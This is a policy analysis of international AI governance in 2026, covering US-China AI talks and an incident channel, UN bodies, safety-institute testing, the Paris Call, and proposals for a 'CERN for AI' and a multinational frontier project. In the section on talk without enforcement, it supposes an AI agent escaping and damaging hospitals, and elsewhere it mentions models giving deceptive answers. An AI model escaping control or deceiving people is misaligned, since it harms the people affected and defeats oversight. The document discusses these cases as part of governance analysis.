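American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

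Donald Trump took the subject up again when he visited China in May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the preparatory talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents, and the US proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The governments held a first session of the dialogue around the time of the visit, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

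Each side then published its own version of the outcome. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) a day later. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese version.

The American and Chinese versions nearly match. In both, the governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in November ("by" November in the American version), and promise a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Stan reports that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but China's English text says "AI". Neither government was referring specifically to superintelligence in the usual sense.

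Neither version defines an incident, names an office to answer the channel, or sets a deadline for one side to warn the other. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention with much more exact rules. It requires a state to promptly warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border and harm them, and to tell them when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. The AI channel could develop into something similar, but governments would have to draft those details.

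The American government also wants to limit how far the talks go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States therefore accepts talks and warnings but has ruled out a body that might one day enforce rules.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

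Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. What they agreed about AI is much harder to establish, because most of the evidence is what each side said afterwards.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes no remarks on AI to Trump and lists no joint commitment on it. The only general outcome it reports is a plan to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had made a similar offer in September, when he told Trump they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

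Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump also said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. These two positions are compatible if he means an agreement between only the United States and China.

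Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

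A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while a rule limited to major operations would let the drone choose if a person had ordered the attack. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

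The agreement on human control of military SI appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing at the time. If a Chinese commander let an AI system launch a non-nuclear attack, American diplomats could quote Bessent but no written commitment.

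None of this slowed the competition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent told his interviewer that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He may be right that rivals can agree to prevent a few things neither wants, but the understanding will come under strain if making a weapon faster requires removing human control.

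Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. That would be a good occasion to put the military understanding in writing, to help it last longer than the Geneva channel did.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership of any forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise each year what research shows about AI's risks and opportunities. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so the subject of Bessent's interview is outside their mandate.

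Like the IPCC, the panel is attractive because it is a mixed group of scientists, whom a country might believe even if it distrusts American companies and Chinese ministries. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Governments can ignore the panel's findings without breaking any rule, and the panel cannot demand data from companies.

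Trump called AI "super intelligence" in a September 2026 address to the UN. His government had asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. While the US government holds that position, more ambitious General Assembly resolutions would change little, because the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, and it has debated AI since 2023. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it can restrain the two leading AI powers only when both have already agreed.

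On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Most of these arrangements have no deadline. However, Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do nearly all the persuading. "Independent oversight" could mean reviewers who read reports or inspectors who enter data centres.

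### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports a large role for the UN but has also proposed a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government offered the city as its headquarters. China presented the organization mainly as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules.

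One measure of China's support is that it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the next conference on 17 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this had frightened Washington into asking for AI talks. That explanation is flattering to Beijing, and American worries about frontier models and stolen intellectual property explain the talks at least as well.

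China can offer these countries strong AI models, which its companies publish for anyone to download. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with them. A government that cannot afford to train a frontier model may care more about getting a good one cheaply than about slowing anyone's AI development.

For the same reason, an organisation that draws on these partners would have little influence over the AI race, since China would be its only member at the frontier. It could spread common standards and perhaps fund data centres, but the United States would not be there to match a Chinese promise of restraint. It could also become the rival forum that Carnegie warned of, with one set of standards for China's partners and another for America's.

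### The network of safety institutes

Technical cooperation has gone further in a smaller group. Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and in November 2024 they launched an international network in San Francisco. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

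The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American and British institutes had already done. The new name fairly describes the members' joint work, which is mostly developing measurement methods.

In their first joint exercise, members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the results. Two governments could therefore examine the same system in good faith and disagree about it. In a second exercise, in 2025, members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. In a third, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

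An agreement that limits dangerous abilities will need tests that all its parties accept, and such tests take years to develop. The network is the only arrangement in the table that has produced any. But its first two exercises used only models that anyone could download, so nobody needed a company's permission. To test a closed model, an institute usually depends on the developer's goodwill or on a national law. The network cannot compel access or stop a release.

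### The Paris Call

The newest of these arrangements is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, backed by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Signers of Macron's Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The criticism seems right, because a company can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model and still keep the promise. Anthropic had already let in outside evaluators on its own terms, and OpenAI announced similar agreements within days, so the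 Call probably added little to what they were already doing.

The alerts are the more useful half, because a government with no frontier developer of its own mostly learns about incidents when a company chooses to publish them. If OpenAI and Anthropic do warn the French and Canadian governments early, those governments can protect their networks before an attack spreads.

Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, in 2018. The United States joined three years later, but China never did, and states continued to carry out cyberattacks. Governments that decline to sign at first can join later, but the 2018 Call offers little reason to think that more signatures will change what governments do.

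### What talk can do without enforcement

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes and starts damaging Chinese hospitals. Chinese officials would have to guess within hours whether the United States had attacked them. By phone, American officials could tell them that it was an accident, which systems were at risk and how to shut the agent out. Both countries gain from that call even if they trust each other about nothing else, so a channel for reporting such incidents is among the easiest things for rivals to agree on.

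A channel for talks between governments is of little use in a crisis if one side won't answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have met several times know whom to ask for and what a normal answer sounds like. They may also be readier to believe an awkward answer, such as that an apparent attack was an accident. That claim is hard to trust because a government that had launched an attack would make it too.

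Shared facts can also affect whether states choose to rush. In the two-state game described earlier, if a state that rushes and wins causes a disaster less than 40% of the time, each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, and talking does not change that. Above 40%, a state that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. A scientific panel without authority over either government could therefore change their behaviour if it moved both governments' estimates of the risk across the 40% threshold.

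Trust then becomes the obstacle. At a 50% risk, a state does better by being careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Talks can raise that confidence only to a limited extent, because a state that secretly plans to rush also benefits from a careful rival, and so has reason to make the same promises as an honest one. Someone therefore has to be able to check whether states are keeping their promises.

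The arrangements of 2026 go roughly this far. They can prevent some accidents from turning into wars, and they may bring governments' views of the danger closer together. But neither the United States nor China can use them to find out whether the other has begun a secret training run, and each remains free to begin one openly. Voluntary pacing by companies, covered in the previous section, has the same weakness.

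### Did the ozone treaty begin this way?

Defenders of weak agreements reply that strong ones often start out weak, and their best example is the effort to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required states to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemicals. Thirty months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs. Every country eventually joined, and production of the controlled gases has nearly ended.

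Vienna deserves part of the credit. It gave scientists and officials a common process, and the conference that adopted it also asked for negotiations on a protocol, if possible by 1987. But other developments came before the protocol was agreed. In May 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits. The protocol's terms also strengthened it. It could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the gases it covered had ratified it, and members had to stop importing those gases from countries that stayed out.

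The incentives to cut CFCs were also unusually strong. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. In the game's terms, care was the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that believes it would lose an AI race by slowing down alone has nearly the opposite incentives.

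Starting with talks can also fail, as it has in climate policy, where the incentives are worse. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and added protocols later, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

The ozone framework helped because it included the main producers and led quickly to negotiations on limits. The US-China dialogue has the right members, but its published task is to exchange views. Guterres has named a date without US support. The Paris Call includes several of the leading companies but neither of the leading states.

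Agreeing on limits also takes time. The first limits on CFCs took effect in July 1989, a little over four years after the Vienna Convention, which people regard as fast. If governments met Guterres's deadline in November 2027 and then moved at the same speed, the first limits on AI would take effect in 2032, whereas Amodei's warning in September was about the next 6 to 12 months.

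## A shared European laboratory modelled on CERN

Governments can also cooperate by funding AI research together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run jointly since 1954. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea in July 2024, but nobody has built one yet. The laboratory's members would share money, researchers and compute, while American and Chinese companies would continue their work as before.

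### How CERN works

Twelve countries signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) in Paris, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. They were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. West Germany signed eight years after the war, alongside neutral Switzerland, communist Yugoslavia and countries that Germany had occupied.

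This was possible partly because the founders restricted CERN's work. Under the convention, CERN does only "pure" and fundamental research, has "no concern with work for military requirements", and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. According to Seifert's history of the founding, Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who campaigned for a shared accelerator, was convinced that real science had to happen without the military.

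A Council of member states runs the laboratory, and each state has one vote, however much it pays. A simple majority settles most questions. The budget, new research programmes and the choice of director-general need a two-thirds majority, and new members need unanimous approval.

CERN members' contributions depend on national income. Members owe a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. Germany owes 252 million and Estonia 2 million, but each has one vote. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together provide 58% of the money, yet they could not block a budget that all the other members supported.

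Two of CERN's lesser-known rules discourage free riding. A country that joins late has to help pay for what the others have already built, so it gains little by waiting. A country that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associate members, including India, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States is only an observer. More than 600 universities and institutes around the world use the facilities, and funding agencies from member and non-member countries help pay for the experiments. CERN spends much of its own budget on the machines.

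### Why CERN succeeded

CERN's founders wanted an accelerator that none of them could afford alone. Once it was built, they gave up very little by sharing it. For example, Portugal learned as much as Germany did when CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

Nobody could sell the particle either, so the members had no profits to divide and no company was trying to hire the physicists away to find it first. CERN did produce one invention of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, but it was a by-product, and CERN made it free for anyone to use in 1993. Secrecy was rarely an issue because the results had no obvious military use.

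Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens put more weight on how the founders set CERN up. They sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Hoos and Irgens list six attributes behind its success:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from industry and from any single nation, with public money only
- a scientist and a political delegate from each member on the governing body
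- large, stable funding that lasts for decades
- concentration in one place
- visiting researchers who take what they learn back home

CERN's rules are good, but member states could accept them more easily because CERN does physics research. Germany can tolerate having the same vote as Estonia because losing a vote at CERN means losing some physics research. It might be less willing to accept an equal vote on whether to release a model that could attack power grids.

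### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The most detailed plan for a European laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) set out the laboratory's scale, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out its institutional design. The laboratory would aim to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications.

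The laboratory would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years. Juijn and colleagues break down their central estimate like this:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each holding two AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
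| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** |

The estimated annual cost is about eight times what CERN's members pay each year, and the Centre for Future Generations compares the total to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The total is modest by the standards of the AI industry, where Anthropic raised more than twice as much in a single share offering this November. The estimate was for a laboratory that would be competitive by 2026, so one founded now would need newer chips and probably a bigger budget.

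Juijn and colleagues would fund three to ten neglected lines of research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or AI systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour. They prefer this approach because they don't expect Europe to beat American companies using the companies' own methods. Petropoulos and colleagues say the laboratory would be worth its cost even if only about one programme in ten met its goal.

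That is a reasonable use of public money, since companies have little reason to fund work that will probably fail. But scale would still be a problem. Juijn and colleagues themselves expect any successful approach to need a great deal of compute to become competitive, and American companies could copy a published breakthrough and scale it up first.

### How the laboratory would run

The plan is named after CERN, which bars military work, but its research model comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency. ARPA, now called DARPA, built the forerunner of the internet.

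A programme director would spend three months developing a research plan with a panel of independent experts. If the leadership approved it, the director would get five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe.

Other programmes would use full-time teams inside the laboratory, because the work is dangerous or needs a stable group, as training a large model does. The plan has two security tiers. Outside partners could join lower-tier work depending on how much the laboratory trusted them. Upper-tier research, such as cybersecurity work that could also help attackers, would nearly always stay in-house.

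The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. If a later model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license its weights to vetted companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell access to them through its own service.

At least a quarter of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, which covers interpretability and reliability. The rest could go to training large models, building applications and developing hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that without this minimum, money would shift to work that produces quick results.

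A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling up and releasing models. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. Private partners could advise the board but not vote.

Two groups of independent experts would report to this board. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releases and check that managers followed the safety rules. Neither could stop a release by itself. A plan written in advance would set out how to tighten oversight as models passed certain levels of capability, so that governments would not have to invent new checks in a crisis.

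The founders would be EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join fully, with a vote and access to upper-tier models, or partially, with neither. The board could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or obstructed the mission. Including Canada and the United Kingdom makes the proposal somewhat similar to the joint frontier project among mid-sized powers covered in the next section.

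The plan covers the rest of the world in much less detail. The laboratory could enforce rules only on its own staff and members, so competition outside it would continue. Petropoulos and colleagues even want the laboratory designed so that it could one day improve the capabilities of the world's most advanced AI.

### What the Commission has done

In her guidelines of 18 July 2024, von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she said she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI" and announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI.

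RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is the closest to a research council. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, which is less than four days of spending under the Centre's plan. It funds research on AI itself and the use of AI in other sciences, mostly through grants to existing institutions.

The European Commission announced the more ambitious Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin a month later, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. France and Germany are partners. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected the project to become the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. In February 2026 the Commission was still looking for experts to advise on how the initiative could meet its goals.

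Its first visible result came from the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that opened on 13 February 2026. It offered one winner the computing power to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The aim was to outperform the best models in the world, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) reports that a group led by the Italian company Domyn won the prize in June. The group will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages.

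Such a model could be useful to European companies and public services. But Meta published a model with about 400 billion parameters in July 2024, so size alone won't put Europe at the frontier.

Most of the money is in the gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. It is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, only about €1 billion is firmly committed, and the chips will still be American.

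National programmes run alongside these. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND says it is spending €125 million on a competition to create three European frontier laboratories, starting with ten teams. Total EU spending on AI is hard to establish. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the money runs through many budget lines and intermediaries and is not labelled consistently.

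### Is any of this a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They say it applied the name of a widely supported idea to gigafactories and a bundle of research grants, neither of which resembles CERN. The table compares CERN with the Centre's plan and the gigafactories.

| | CERN | The Centre's plan | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Treaty between states | EU law | EU call for bids |
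| Who decides | Member states, one vote each | Member states, votes partly weighted by money | Mainly the companies that win contracts |
| Who pays | Member states | EU, member states and companies | EU and private investors |
| Location | One main site | One research hub and one to five computing campuses | Seven data centres |
| Shared research programme | Yes | Yes | No |

Their objection is right, mainly because there would be no laboratory to decide what Europe as a whole should try to discover. Seven gigafactories would hold at least 700,000 chips, against 400,000 in the Centre's plan, and would cost about as much. If private investors do pay their share, Europe will have the computing power for a CERN for AI, but companies will rent the chips for their own purposes.

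The Centre's plan also fails parts of their test, because it accepts private money and has no treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a "joint undertaking", a body that the EU can create under its existing treaties, because it can be set up quickly. One such body, EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was working ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's convention took effect more than two and a half years after the first agreement between governments.

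EuroHPC was set up quickly, but it struggled to recruit. It had 36 staff when EU auditors reviewed its 2023 accounts, while the plan for the Centre calls for 3,000. Petropoulos and colleagues blame rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself and think that a new body could avoid them. A later government would still find it harder to cut funding for a body created by treaty, which matters if the research takes decades.

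### Different institutions under one name

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found 14 well-known proposals and 3 projects under way that had been called a "CERN for AI". They include a public counterweight to companies, an institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier AI. Wright had complained in 2023 that it was often unclear whether such proposals were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

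The Centre's plan is the main example of a public rival to AI companies, though it also includes a large safety programme. Marcus, who started the discussion, still favours a CERN-style laboratory, but for AI safety. Chatham House also considers CERN as a model for safety research, and points out that such an institute would need privileged access to companies' models.

Other versions mainly share computing power. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) pools compute, data and talent from partners in several countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The EU's chief scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute to help scientists use AI. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts this proposal with the Centre's more centralised design.

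Supporters of the distributed version told Science|Business that a single site would be outdated and that most CERN scientists already work elsewhere. Juijn and colleagues reply that chips must exchange data at high speed during training, so spreading them across every member country would waste money. Both arguments can be right, because it is easier to spread out researchers than chips. The Centre's own plan keeps the chips in a few places and lets most of the researchers work from many locations.

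The most radical version is a merger of the leading developers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes combining frontier AI efforts into one highly secure, safe and transparent project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the idea deserves more serious study than it has had. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a related scheme in which a single international facility would do all frontier training runs.

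Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a similar hope. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close, and he has used CERN as the model for this.

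Someone who backs a "CERN for AI" could therefore want either another competitor in AI development or an end to that competition. Politicians can win support from both camps by leaving the details open, which may help explain why the phrase has lasted.

### Where the comparison with CERN breaks down

CERN's machines can run for decades. Its Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still feeds particles to newer accelerators. But AI chips last only about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so replacing the €13 billion of chips in the Centre's plan would alone cost more than €3 billion a year, well over twice what CERN's members now pay in total each year.

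Physicists came to CERN because few other places had comparable machines. AI researchers can already use enormous computing power at private companies, at salaries most public bodies can't match. The Centre allows for an average staff cost of €500,000 a year. That might attract people who care about public research, but probably not many researchers with company offers in the millions.

AI is also harder to share because a country that gets a powerful model first can sell it or use it in war, and other countries would worry about how it divided the benefits. The Centre's licensing scheme and security tiers are sensible responses, but they introduce secrets and profits that CERN never had to manage. Weighted votes make sense for the same reason, although small countries might then doubt that the laboratory was really theirs.

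The biggest difference between CERN and a shared AI laboratory is that CERN never had to restrain anyone. American physicists could build a rival accelerator without endangering Europe, and the rivalry sometimes helped. If unsafe AI anywhere can harm people everywhere, a careful European laboratory protects Europeans only if it changes how AI is developed elsewhere.

Particle physics is more like safety research than like building frontier models. Methods for detecting deceptive answers from a model, for example, are useful to every country and lose little of their value when others have them. Some safety work also makes models more capable or easier to sell, so it overlaps with frontier development. But a laboratory that concentrated on safety could publish much more of its work than one that trained frontier models, and its members would have less to fight over.

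### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some campaigners for binding international limits on AI argued in 2026 that the idea of a shared laboratory is a distraction. They assume that catastrophe could be close and that governments lack enforcement and political will more than they lack research.

They argue that the version governments might fund, a new laboratory trying to catch up with American companies, would start two or three generations behind and do little for safety. The version that would greatly reduce the danger is a pause combined with a merger of all the leading developers. They would support this but consider it unrealistic because the companies' leaders would never give up control. They would rather have governments agree on red lines and then create an inspectorate, an approach covered later under international regulators.

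In the model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a sixth team to five raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 67%, while merging all six removes it. These figures assume that the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities and see losing as no better than disaster. The model also assumes that a newcomer is as likely to win as any other team, so a European laboratory that started years behind would add much less danger. It would also have less influence on the leaders.

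Pataki and Reddel, who worked on the Centre's plan, present the laboratory as a way both to help make AI more trustworthy and to secure Europe's economy and standing in the world. These aims can conflict. If the laboratory had a model that would earn billions but needed another year of safety testing, the governments on its board would have funded the laboratory for both revenue and safety, and industry would press them to release the model.

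Public control would still improve on what exists now. Voters can remove a government that approves a reckless release, but not the board of an American company. Independent experts would also publish parts of their audits, which the laboratory's managers could not suppress. These checks would mostly help with the laboratory's own models. They could influence other developers if European companies and public bodies preferred to buy AI that had been through them, but those buyers would have to accept a weaker product if the laboratory's models still lagged behind.

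In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier argues that governments should put joint research on AI's risks ahead of international rules. The order seems less important than he suggests, since governments can negotiate while scientists work, and a laboratory's money would mostly come from research and industry budgets that diplomats do not use. But he is right that the research is needed. A red line against deceptive AI is hard to enforce if nobody can reliably detect deception, and somebody has to make good use of the time a pause gains.

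If the Centre's minimum of a quarter for foundational research applied to the whole budget, it would come to nearly €8 billion over three years. Governments could spend that on a safety institute without trying to catch up. The institute would avoid most of the dilemma, because it would not add a competitor or need the companies to merge. It would also be cheaper than the full plan and closer to what made CERN work.

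A laboratory that did not train its own models would still need access to the companies' most capable ones, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it for compliance or serious risks, but not for years of open-ended research. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access, on terms the companies set. European governments would have to negotiate broader access with companies that are mostly American, and they would have more to offer if the gigafactories gave them computing power to trade.

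## A joint frontier project by countries other than the United States and China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of governments extending beyond Europe jointly develop AI that matches the best American systems. A European laboratory modelled on CERN could do valuable research without reaching that level. The paper's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Holger Hoos, who also campaigns for a European "CERN for AI". The proposed members are "AI bridge powers", the paper's term for countries that have substantial research talent, data and compute, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

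### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues start from a dilemma. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI comes to depend on the supplying country, which could then copy sensitive data, worsen the terms of trade or withhold its best models. A country that holds back to avoid this dependence falls behind as others use AI to advance in industry, science and war.

Events soon supported the warning about dependency. In June 2026, a US order banned foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Less than two weeks before the order, the company had offered the strongest of them, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

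In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and barely considered its allies. This gives allies little reassurance, because a country cannot easily negotiate an end to a dispute that has nothing to do with it.

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a bridge power to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | How close to the frontier? | How much control? | Cost |
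|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, while access lasts | Little; the supplier can cut service | Low at first |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial; may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Form a partnership | Competitive, if members pool resources and choose well | Strong, through joint government | Shared |

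The paper concludes that partnership is "the only viable path" to the frontier that protects sovereignty at a manageable cost. But its table rates the first three strategies on their current performance and the partnership on what it might achieve. The table also presents the strategies as alternatives, although a country could combine them, for example by importing models for its offices and running open models in its hospitals.

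### Why countries can share the cost of training

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, restates the blueprint's case and compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Ten countries that each spent $6.6 billion training their own model would spend $66 billion in total, but if they trained one model together and split the cost equally, each would pay $660 million.

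Running the model brings no such saving. Every answer uses some chip time, so a country whose people ask twice as many questions needs about twice as many chips, with or without partners. The members could still get a discount by buying chips together.

Partners can share the cost of the final training run and of the other compute used in development. This includes compute for experiments, failed runs and the AI agents that write much of an AI company's code. A partnership would pay for all of this once, however many members it had.

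### How much compute the members have

The blueprint measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. By its figures, in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% of the US total and a third of China's. At roughly $30,000 per H100, including servers and cabling, the six countries' 79,000 would have cost about $2.4 billion, less than the $3 billion Abecassis and colleagues give for the hardware of a single leading cluster that year.

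These counts add up to only 1.4 million chips, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The proportions are therefore more useful than the totals, and newer data show similar proportions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the compute the world has added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Gulf states that might never join. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site reporting on Epoch AI's data.

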